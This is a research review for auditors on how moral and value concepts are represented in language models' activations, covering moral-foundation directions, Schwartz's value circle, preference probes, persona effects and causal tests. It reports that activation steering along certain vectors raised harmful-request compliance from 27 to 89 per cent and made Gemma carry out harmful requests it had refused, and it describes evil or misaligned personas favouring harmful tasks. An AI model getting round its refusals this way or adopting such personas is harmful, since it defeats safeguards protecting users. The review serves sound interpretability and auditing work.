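*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* claims that moral structure emerges during pretraining, based on a larger set of seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It studied each in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned model trained further to follow requests. It used just over 200 one-sentence vignettes for each of the five original foundations and a similar number about social norms, which concern convention rather than morality. Each foundation's direction was its average last-token activation minus the average for social norms.

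They then projected Reddit posts onto these directions. Trained annotators had labelled the posts by foundation, and the researchers kept only those with one confident label. In every base model, posts about a foundation tended to score higher on that foundation's direction than non-moral posts did. The researchers conclude that the geometry of these directions aligns with human moral perception.

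The agreement is modest. Across the seven base models, the median AUROC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Even these figures come from the layer that best separated the posts for each model and foundation. The directions carry over from invented vignettes to real posts, a demanding test, but they would sort individual posts badly.

This test also covers only one foundation at a time, so it doesn't show how the foundations are arranged. To measure that, the researchers fitted a direction between each pair of foundations and calculated how far apart the two sets of posts lay along it, in units of the spread within each set. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, at distances between 0.06 and 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models. Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 models, with a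 distance of 0.82 from authority in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The theory, by contrast, groups fairness with care and sanctity with authority.

### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies tested different things. One reports agreement with human judgement, and the other reports no evidence of the structure that psychologists predict. The Reddit result means that the directions partly match human labels, but neither study found the two groups.

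Their maps are also more alike than their conclusions. In the OLMo table above, loyalty and authority have the highest cosine, and fairness is closer to authority than to care. Care and sanctity have the lowest average cosines with the other foundations. Reblitz-Richardson reports that clustering grouped these two at 10 of 16 layers and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. But the paper lists every cosine for three layers, and at all three the cosine between care and sanctity is below average. Clustering may group them mainly because both are far from the other foundations, much as they are in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*.

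The studies do differ on whether loyalty and authority are separate. In OLMo their cosine is 0.33, so they are far from identical, while the Reddit distances suggest that they nearly coincide. Several differences in method could explain this:

- The models don't overlap. One study used only OLMo base models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the other used larger models from other developers, half of them instruction-tuned.
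- The contrast texts differ. Matched neutral sentences leave in whatever all moral texts share, and subtracting one foundation from another removes it.
- One study averaged activations over all tokens, and the other read the last token.
- The OLMo probes had 32 training pairs for each foundation, and the other directions had about 200 vignettes on each side.
- A small Reddit distance has two possible causes. The model may hardly distinguish loyalty from authority, or a direction fitted to tidy vignettes may not work on Reddit posts.

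The two-group prediction is also a doubtful standard for judging a model. Atari and colleagues found that relations between the foundations vary considerably from country to country, and no single grouping holds everywhere. A model that lacks the two groups may therefore be no further from human morality than some human populations are.

### Steering along the foundation directions

If a model uses these directions to produce its answers, adding them to its activations should change those answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested this by adding the directions while the 14 models answered a moral foundations questionnaire, at strengths of up to 20 per cent of a typical activation's length. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the strength. The average slope for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was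 1.42, so the greatest strength raised a score by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Additions of this size lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the models tested.

The figure of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tried every layer and picked the one with the largest positive slope and a good straight-line fit. Adding a small amount of almost any vector has a roughly proportional effect, and with dozens of layers, some of the effects would be positive by chance. Repeating the search with random directions would show how often that happens. Reblitz-Richardson's preliminary steering tests also lack a comparison with random directions. In OLMo-2 7B, they found that removing a foundation's direction harmed text about that foundation more than text about others.

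A second experiment on the 14 models is more convincing. The researchers steered the models along the direction from authority to care, then gave them a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values. Based on research on people, this steering should raise benevolence and universalism and lower tradition and conformity. Across these four values and two broader scores that partly combine them, 64 of 84 changes were in the predicted direction, while about 42 would be expected by chance. The 84 results are not independent, and the Mistral base model moved in the wrong direction every time. On a question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved in the predicted direction. Still, the researchers chose the layer using the moral questionnaire, not to produce these effects, so the results suggest that the care and authority directions also affect related values.

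### A test of Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory makes a more detailed prediction than two groups, because it places every value on a circle. Abootorabi and colleagues used a version with 20 values, which splits power, for example, into dominance over people and control of resources. They spaced the values evenly, so neighbours are 360/20 = 18 degrees apart. For two values $k$ steps apart by the shorter route, the predicted similarity is

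$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

The 20 values form 190 pairs. Neighbours such as achievement and dominance get 0.95, values five steps apart get 0, and opposites such as independent thought and tradition get −1.

Most of the texts came from a collection of real arguments that annotators had labelled with values. Abootorabi and colleagues turned the conclusion of each argument into a question and used its premise as the answer that expresses the value. A language model wrote a value-neutral answer for contrast. They fitted a direction for each value on a sample of 200 of these items, subtracted the average of all 20 directions and computed the cosines. They ranked the 190 pairs of values by predicted similarity and by measured cosine, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings are identical, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. Subtracting the average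 removes anything that all 20 values share, so this test cannot detect a common component like the one in OLMo.

They compared seven ways of finding and applying a direction. Four start from the difference between activations for the two kinds of answer. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the difference in means. Sparse activation steering (SAS) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. SphericalSteer rotates the activation, and ODESteer moves it in many small steps. The other three methods, BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer, derive a vector from how it should change the model's answers. The gain in the table is how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose the answer that expresses the value.

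| Method | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B base | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B tuned | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B base | Gain, Qwen base | Gain, Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | n/a | n/a |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
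| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The best correlation, 0.51, shows a real but loose resemblance to the circle. In a linear fit, the predicted similarities would account for about a quarter of the variation in the cosines. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the match under CAA improved with size, from 0.25 for the smallest model to 0.46 for the one with 9 billion parameters. Capability alone doesn't explain the match, since the much larger Gemma-4-31B reached only 0.38.

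Abootorabi and colleagues report very small p-values, below one in a trillion for the best result, but these treat the 190 pairs as independent. Each direction appears in 19 pairs, so one badly fitted direction can distort many cosines. Shuffling the names of the 20 values many times and recomputing the correlation each time would give a fairer p-value. The higher correlations would probably remain significant, but the lowest of those now reported as significant might not.

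A more serious problem is that many of the arguments have several value labels. An argument that expresses both achievement and dominance can help define both directions, which would make them similar whatever the model encodes. Such overlaps are probably most common between neighbours on the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore repeated the test, using arguments with only one label where they could, about half the time. In the Qwen base model, the result for SAS fell from 0.51 to 0.31 and the result for CAA from 0.46 to 0.32.

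They point out that the figure for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and attribute part of the decline to the change of sample. But overlapping texts would have raised that figure too, so the fall doesn't rule out overlap. Some of the original match probably came from shared arguments, although a clear correlation remains. The exact wording seems to matter much less, because the SAS and CAA results for the same model were still 0.44 and 0.46 after a language model paraphrased every text.

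The three methods that start from the desired answers found almost none of the circle. On Qwen, two of them still changed the model's choices about as much as most of the other methods did. This is possible because these methods can return any vector that makes the desired answer more likely, whether or not the model uses that vector to represent the value. On Llama, all three gained far less than SAS, CAA and SphericalSteer. The Qwen result still shows that a vector that reliably makes a model choose "tradition" may reveal little about how the model encodes tradition.

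The methods also differed in how steering towards one value affected the others. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and tested the other 19. With the four activation-based methods, the effect tended to be most positive for neighbouring values and to decline towards the opposite side of the circle. The answer-based methods showed little of this pattern on Qwen and the reverse on Llama. Overlapping labels may have contributed to the positive effect on neighbours too, because a test question about one value may also express its neighbour.

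Abootorabi and colleagues applied the same methods to moral foundations and found some sign of the two groups, which had not appeared in the other studies. With the activation-based methods, cosines between foundations in the same group were 0.04 to 0.10 higher than cosines between foundations in different groups. They used the revised list of six foundations and counted proportionality, one of the two halves of fairness, as a binding foundation. This may explain part of the difference from the other studies, since the Reddit study had found fairness close to authority. The evidence is still thin because six foundations can be split into groups of two and four in only 15 ways, so a shuffling test could not have given a p-value below 0.067.

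### What instruction tuning changes

Every method matched the circle less closely in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B than in the base version. The best correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33. Abootorabi and colleagues call this "value geometry drift" and suggest that tuning conflicts with a rich internal representation of values.

That conclusion rests on a single pair of models, and results for other model families are mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that tuning made posts about all five foundations harder to distinguish from non-moral posts in Qwen2.5-7B. Tuning made posts about care much easier to distinguish in Llama-3.1-8B, and posts about sanctity much easier to distinguish in Mistral-7B. The Llama directions also became more consistent. Posts about a foundation scored lower than non-moral posts at 33 per cent of layers before tuning and at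 4 per cent after.

Steering experiments show the same division. Qwen base models responded two to four times as strongly as their tuned versions, while tuning raised the average slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B. These measurements don't test how values are arranged, so they can't contradict the circle result, but they suggest that the decline may be specific to how Qwen's developers tune their models. Repeating the circle test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be an easy check.

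### Geometry and priorities

A model can encode something like Schwartz's circle simply because it has learned how people write about values. People who argue for ambition often mention status, and people who argue for tradition are often responding to arguments for independence. A model must learn these associations to predict such texts.

The directions also contain a good deal of subject matter. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used sparse autoencoders to look for narrower directions close to each foundation's. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, those close to care included directions for graphic accounts of atrocities and material about internet filters, and those close to authority included directions for company organisation charts and job titles such as "assistant professor". An auditor could check how much subject matter contributes by recomputing the 20-by-20 matrix from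 word counts or a separate text encoder. If that matrix fitted the circle equally well, the original fit would not be evidence of anything beyond the content of the texts.

Even a perfect circle would not show which values the model prioritizes. In Schwartz's theory, people share roughly the same circle but rank the values on it differently. Someone who values success most and someone who values helping others most would agree that the two aims often conflict. Cosines likewise measure the angle between two directions, not which value takes priority. Two models could have identical cosine matrices even if one always advises a user to take a promotion and the other always advises staying near an ailing parent.

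## Telling the model's own preferences from values it only describes

A model may keep advising users to take a promotion because it favours promotions, or because a prompt told it to play an ambitious careers coach. Its activations would contain information about ambition in both cases, and also if it were only summarising a novel about an ambitious clerk.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, call a representation evaluative if it encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context, and descriptive if it encodes some other property. In their example, a model may represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive. Much that sounds evaluative is descriptive in this sense, because a model can represent that most people condemn an act, or that the villain of a story enjoys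 it, without preferring anything itself. The moral direction in Sentence-BERT is descriptive as far as anyone has shown, since Sentence-BERT never chooses between options.

A preference can change while its object stays the same. Someone who has just eaten three ice creams finds a fourth as cold as the others but much less attractive. An auditor can therefore distinguish a model's own preferences from values it only describes by keeping the text fixed, changing what the model prefers and checking whether the score read from the activations also changes. This test requires a measure of preference that doesn't come from the activations.

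### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, obtained such a measure from forced choices. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented two outcomes in each prompt, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 23 models, presenting each pair in both orders and usually asking each question ten times.

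The order in which the two outcomes are listed matters because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter, regardless of which outcome that letter labels. In such cases, GPT-4o leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B. If a model always picks A, averaging the two orders gives each outcome 50 per cent, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. Utilities fitted to the averaged choices predicted new choices markedly better than those fitted without averaging.

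They fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each choice then amounts to drawing one number for each outcome and picking the outcome with the higher one. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

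where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose the fit gave these values:

| Outcome | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty falls by 10% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| You receive a kayak | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| You receive $10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The means for the fall in poverty and the kayak differ by 1, and √(0.36 + 0.64) is 1, so the model should choose the fall in poverty with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent. It should choose the kayak over the $10 with probability Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent. The auditor can use the same numbers to predict a choice they may never have tested, between the fall in poverty and the $10. Dividing 1.5 by √0.72 gives about 1.77, so the model should choose the fall in poverty with probability Φ(1.77), or 96 per cent.

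Fitting searches for the means and standard deviations that make the observed choices most likely. It can succeed only if the choices are roughly consistent. If the model usually chose the $10 over the fall in poverty but still made the other two choices above, no set of means could reproduce all three. Such cycles made up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. Adding 5 to every mean would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so zero isn't a neutral point, and a negative utility doesn't show that the model dislikes an outcome.

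Mazeika and colleagues then ran each outcome through the models separately and trained linear probes to predict its utility from the activations. The probes predicted choices more accurately in larger models, where they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The researchers conclude that the models represent utility internally.

A purely descriptive probe could produce the same trend by detecting features of an outcome, such as whether it involves money or mass death, and weighting them by how the model usually chooses. Larger models probably represent such features better, and their choices are more consistent and so easier to predict. The choices are also fairly weak evidence of preference, because nothing happens after the model answers "A". Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences. When they asked open questions instead,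 such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option in just over 60 per cent of cases.

### A probe trained on task choices

Gilg and colleagues gave the choice a small consequence by having the model carry out whichever of two tasks it picked. This brings the measurement closer to a revealed preference. They used 6,000 tasks from five collections, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They tested two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B.

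To find a direction, they ran each task through the model alone and recorded the activation at the boundary between the user's message and the reply. They fitted a linear probe to the utilities of 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to choose its settings and tested it on the last 1,000. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. Its predictions had these correlations with the utilities:

| Model | New tasks | New topics |
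|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

For the last column, they trained the probe on 13 of the 14 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. A probe that had only learned that Gemma likes mathematics would be of little use on a topic it wasn't trained on.

As a text-only baseline, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a separate text encoder. The probes on both models beat this baseline, by a wider margin on new topics. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, used a simpler encoder, which scored 0.35 on new topics compared with 0.82 for Gemma.

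That report also found that activations from the base version of Gemma predicted the tuned model's utilities with a correlation of 0.63, although the base model had made none of the choices. Base models may already represent what the speaker in a text would value, or they may have complex descriptive features that happen to correlate with what the tuned model later prefers. A high correlation on new tasks is compatible with both explanations, so it can't establish that a direction is evaluative.

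### Changing the preference while the task stays fixed

Gilg and colleagues changed the model's preferences by putting sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before the task. On tasks about cheese and the other subjects they tried, changes in the probe's score had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. The correlation was still 0.88 when prompts set two preferences against each other, for example by telling the model that it loves cheese and finds mathematics boring before giving it a mathematics problem about cheese.

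The most fine-grained test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, so that the person was either fascinated by a subject or found it dull. When the two versions were compared using the probe, the matching task ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions mention the subject, so a probe that only detected words shared by the biography and the task would not have produced this result.

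The most demanding test used a character whose preferences oppose those of the Assistant, the helpful character a chat model plays by default. The prompt described Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For every request, they supplied a reply that carried it out and read the activation at the end of that reply. The table gives, for Gemma, the average score of the harmful texts minus that of the harmless ones.

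| Probe | Default Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Both probes score harm lower under the Assistant. Under the evil persona, the encoder still does, but the preference vector scores it higher. Gilg and colleagues infer that the evil persona appears to use the direction learned from the Assistant to represent its preferred tasks as good. A control persona called Aura, whose prompt describes an AI with subjective experience, narrowed the gap without reversing it, so a persona prompt alone doesn't cause the reversal.

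The flip occurred only in Gemma, and only at the end of the supplied reply. At the end of the user's request, and at both places in Qwen, the evil persona shrank the difference but did not reverse it. The encoder plays no character and can respond only to the words, yet its score also moved, by 2.2 points compared with 5.7 for the preference vector. On true and false statements, an instruction to lie reversed the encoder's reading. Gilg and colleagues accept that the encoder may also pick up some evaluative information, because it was fitted to the same utilities. The difference between the two probes is therefore partly one of degree.

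The preference vector may also represent something broader than preferences between tasks, such as whether a text is good or acceptable by the standards of the character the model is playing. The researchers trained the vector only on task choices, yet it separates true statements from false ones in both models.

### Steering the choice

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues took 150 pairs of tasks and, at layer 23 of Gemma, added the direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. Each change was at most 6 per cent of a typical activation's length. The strongest push against a task reduced the model's chance of choosing it to about 1 per cent, and the strongest push in its favour raised the chance to about 99 per cent. This worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

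Steering only one of the tasks had a weaker effect. When both tasks were harmless, steering against one could make the model avoid it completely, but steering toward it made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room for an increase.

Layer 23 was best for steering and layer 32 for reading, and another experiment suggests why. The researchers copied the activation at the end of a prompt into a second prompt that presented the same two tasks in the opposite order. Copying it at any single layer from 28 to 34 flipped more than half of the choices, while copying it at layer 35 or any layer up to 24 flipped almost none. Gemma therefore seems to assess the tasks at each task's own tokens in the middle layers, then carry the result to the end of the prompt. A probe can easily read the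 result there, but steering at that stage is too late to change the task tokens.

This may also explain why the effect was much smaller in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, where steering shifted choices by about 17 per cent. That report used a direction from layer 31, close to the best layer for reading. An auditor who steers only at the layer where a probe reads best could easily conclude that the direction has little effect on the model's choices.

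Gilg and colleagues call the steering range exploratory because they chose the 6 per cent limit after looking at the results, and some of the tasks had already appeared in the smaller set they used to choose the layer. Only Gemma's direction has passed the causal test so far. On Qwen, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate moved choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, even though the probe was slightly more accurate on Qwen. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs, and the model may need a different steering method because it sends each token through only some of its sub-networks.

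Directions other than the preference vector also contain information about preferences. After removing the vector from the recorded activations, the researchers could train a new probe that did almost as well on new tasks, though not on new topics. When they removed it while Gemma was running, 98 to 99 per cent of its choices stayed the same, so Gemma doesn't need the vector to make a choice, even though the vector can change one. The researchers suggest that the choice depends on many directions at once. They say their experiments don't test whether models have experiences that feel good or bad.

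### Whose preferences the probe measures

The evil persona and the Assistant share the same weights, so "the model's preferences" is an incomplete description unless it specifies the persona. A single line of prompt can change those preferences. Mazeika and colleagues started their questions with a line such as "You are Joe Biden" and fitted utilities for a series of simulated politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13.

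Gilg and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one character works on another, using the Assistant and six prompted characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil persona. The Assistant's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the evil persona's, yet the Assistant's probe, applied to activations recorded under the evil prompt, predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24. For all 42 combinations of training and test character, the probe did better than the correlation between the two characters' utilities would suggest, so some information about preferences carries over between characters.

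Across the 30 combinations that leave out the Assistant, a probe's predictions still correlated more strongly with the utilities of its training character (0.67) than with those of the character the model was playing (0.43). An auditor who trains a probe on the Assistant and applies it to another character will probably get a mixture of the two characters' utilities.

Probes also transfer unreliably. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a correlation of −0.16 for the same Damien Kross character, while the later paper reports 0.24. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, the correlation was −0.10 when the probe was transferred from the Assistant to the sadist and 0.05 in the other direction. The correlation was higher, at 0.25, for a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to be misaligned. A probe that worked before fine-tuning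 may therefore be useless afterwards, and the auditor can find out only by measuring the new model's choices.

### Values shown by default and on request

Using prompts to bring out a value causes a different problem. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected two sets of answers to real user questions, one with an empty system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) and one with a system prompt telling the model to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers in each set by whether they expressed the value. The difference in mean activations between answers that did and didn't express it gave an "intrinsic" direction for the first set and a "prompted" direction for the second.

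The two directions overlap only partly. The table shows how much steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along each direction raised the relevant score on Schwartz's questionnaire, which has a six-point scale.

| Direction | Whole direction | After removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +0.23 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.31 |

The prompted direction keeps more than half its effect without its overlap with the intrinsic direction, and much of what remains isn't specific to any one value. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each of ten values. The resulting vectors were similar, with an average cosine of 0.48. They then added the average of these vectors to the model's activations while giving it harmful requests and a system prompt that encouraged compliance. On one standard set of requests, the attack's success rate rose from 27 to 89 per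 cent. They conclude that what the ten vectors share promotes compliance with instructions.

This is unsurprising given how they computed the prompted direction. The model was told to prioritise the value before every answer in that set, so the answers that express the value are also the ones in which it obeyed. The difference between those answers and the rest therefore reflects obedience as well as the value. Zou and colleagues instead used opposite instructions, to act as a highly moral or a highly immoral person, which should avoid much of this problem because the model can obey both.

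"Intrinsic" is too strong a name for the other direction. In one pair of examples, the answer that expresses achievement responds to a user who wants a higher salary, while the matching answer without achievement responds to a user who wants to stop measuring self-worth by productivity. The direction may therefore partly separate kinds of question. An empty system prompt also doesn't remove the persona, since a chat model still answers as the Assistant.

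The preference vector might also partly reflect obedience, since adding the vector made Gemma carry out 65 per cent of a set of harmful requests that it otherwise always refused. Gilg and colleagues argue against this explanation because steering could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, against its prompt. A simple further check would be to compute Gemma's compliance direction and compare it with the preference vector.

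### The Assistant among other characters

If a reading depends on which character the model is playing, the auditor needs a way to identify that character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for one in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to answer the same 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and bards. They then averaged the activations over each character's answers, with separate averages for full and partial role-play, and applied PCA to the resulting 377 to 463 vectors per model.

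The first component was similar in all three models, with the characters' positions on it correlating at more than 0.92 between any two models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were towards one end, and professionals such as evaluators, reviewers and analysts were towards the other. The researchers then projected the default Assistant's average activation onto the component and found it only 3 per cent of the full range from the professional end. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 27 per cent from the nearer end.

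The first PCA component was useful here because the prompts varied the character and kept the questions the same. Lu and colleagues advise against relying on it, since it might represent something else in another model. They define the Assistant Axis as a difference in means, subtracting the other characters' average activation from the default Assistant's. The axis's cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

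Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt another identity. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

A model can also move along the axis without any instruction to play a role. In simulated conversations, all three models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. A preference score measured on the tenth turn of an emotional conversation may therefore reflect a rather different character from one measured on the first turn.

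The axis measures distance from the Assistant but doesn't identify the values of the character that has replaced it. "Angel" and "demon" lie at similar distances, but the demon prompt led to more harmful answers. The list of characters is also incomplete, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, and language models played the users in the conversations. A low score is a reason to measure the model's choices again.

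### What to fix and report about the persona

In an audit of preferences, the auditor should name both the character that made the choices used to fit the utilities and the character that was active when the auditor recorded the activations. The report should give the exact system prompt or state that there was none. A neutral prompt may make little difference. Gemma's utilities for 200 tasks with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." had a correlation of 0.975 with its utilities without it. That result covers only one model, though, and the check is easy to repeat.

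The auditor should also take every reading at the same position in the text, since Gemma's score flipped at the end of the reply but not at the end of the request. Single-turn prompts are the easiest to compare because earlier turns of a conversation can change the active character. For longer conversations, the auditor can record both the preference score and the projection onto the Assistant Axis at every turn.

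Before calling a direction evaluative, the auditor should repeat the reading while the model plays at least one character with opposed preferences, measure that character's choices afresh, and run a text encoder on the same prompts. If the choices reverse but the direction's scores don't, the direction is probably descriptive. The case for an evaluative direction is much stronger if its scores reverse along with the choices and the encoder's scores don't.

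A finding about a model's preferences should state its conditions so that others can check it. "Gemma prefers mathematics" is too general, because the preference depends on the prompt. With no system prompt and on the first turn, Gemma-3-27B tends to choose mathematics over harmful requests, but when the prompt describes a persona called Damien Kross, the same model favours harmful requests over every other topic.

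## Testing whether the model uses the direction

Suppose a model reduces each story to two numbers, (v, b). The value of v is 1 if the narrator is honest and −1 if not, and b is 1 if the story ends happily and −1 if it ends badly. When someone asks whether the narrator behaved well, the model answers yes if b is positive and no if it is negative. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads honesty without error. But if the auditor changes v from 1 to −1, or to 100, the answer stays the same, because it depends only on b.

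A steering experiment can hide this. If every honest story in the stimulus set ends happily and every dishonest one ends badly, the difference in means is (2, 2) and the direction is (0.71, 0.71). Steering along it changes both numbers, and the change in b changes the answer. The auditor can use this direction to read honesty perfectly on these texts and to steer the model's verdicts, but the verdicts still don't depend on honesty.

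### Readable but unused

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, looked for information that BERT encodes but doesn't use. If BERT uses a grammatical property to predict words, its predictions should get worse when that property is removed from its activations. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because others may carry the same information. They therefore fitted a linear probe, projected its directions out of the activations, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until the probes did barely better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

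| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

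Probes could find the boundaries of phrases, but removing that information did not lower the model's score. Removing part of speech lowered the score by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. We can learn little from the first row, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in this version of BERT's activations destroys nearly everything in them.

The result for phrases applies only to the layer and task that Elazar and colleagues tested. They suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The input also included the word BERT had to predict. When they hid that word, removing the information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did.

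In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small models to close nested brackets, as in ([{}]). This task has a known solution, in which the last bracket to open must close first. Probes could read the number of open brackets, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions the probes used did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1. Further interventions showed that the directions do help determine where the model's attention goes. Removing them had not revealed this, because an ablation tests only the route it cuts.

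A model can also give a wrong answer while encoding the right one. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9 per cent of the cases that the model got wrong, compared with about 2 per cent expected from guessing.

### Four kinds of test

Zou and colleagues set out four kinds of experiment in 2023:

- Correlation: the auditor checks whether scores on the direction predict the property in new texts.
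- Manipulation: the auditor strengthens or weakens the direction and compares the output with a baseline.
- Termination: the auditor removes the direction and measures how much performance falls, to test whether the model needs it.
- Recovery: the auditor removes the whole concept, puts back only the direction and measures how much performance returns, to test whether the direction is enough.

For an activation $h$ and a direction $d$ of length one, steering and ablation are

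$$h' = h + \alpha d \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Take the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.8, 0.6), which give a score of 3. Steering with a strength of 2 produces (4.6, 2.2), which scores 5. Ablation produces (0.6, −0.8), which scores 0. Neither changes anything at right angles to the direction.

Zou and colleagues used three of these tests to compare ways of finding a direction for wellbeing in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For correlation, they used the direction to order pairs of scenarios from ETHICS. For manipulation, they cut off 250 scenarios midway and had the model continue each twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A sentiment classifier then judged whether the first continuation was more positive. For termination, they projected the direction out and measured the drop in accuracy.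 They did not run a recovery test.

Logistic regression ordered the pairs best, but steering with its weights had little or no effect on the continuations. A direction computed from a difference between prompts did well on correlation and manipulation, but removing it caused no noticeable drop. PCA did well on all three tests, and difference in means did best overall. But the manipulation test is fairly easy to pass, because a direction that only made the wording more cheerful would also pass a sentiment classifier.

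A direction that passes causal tests can still give false alarms. Zou and colleagues built an indicator of immorality for another model, Vicuna-33B-Uncensored. The indicator rose on output about threatening children with a gun, but also on the words "use the gun" in harmless output. They suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral acts and that the indicator may not reliably track intent. Steering cannot reveal this kind of error, so the auditor has to read the direction on harmless texts that share words with harmful ones.

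### Why the best probe can steer badly

The direction given by a probe's weights can differ from the direction in which the activations move when the value changes. Suppose the activation is (v + n, n), where v is the value and n is something irrelevant, such as how formal the text is. The model's output depends only on the first number. The best way to read v is to subtract the second number from the first, so the probe's direction is (0.71, −0.71). But changing v moves the activation along (1, 0), which is also the direction of the difference in means if formality is balanced between the two groups.

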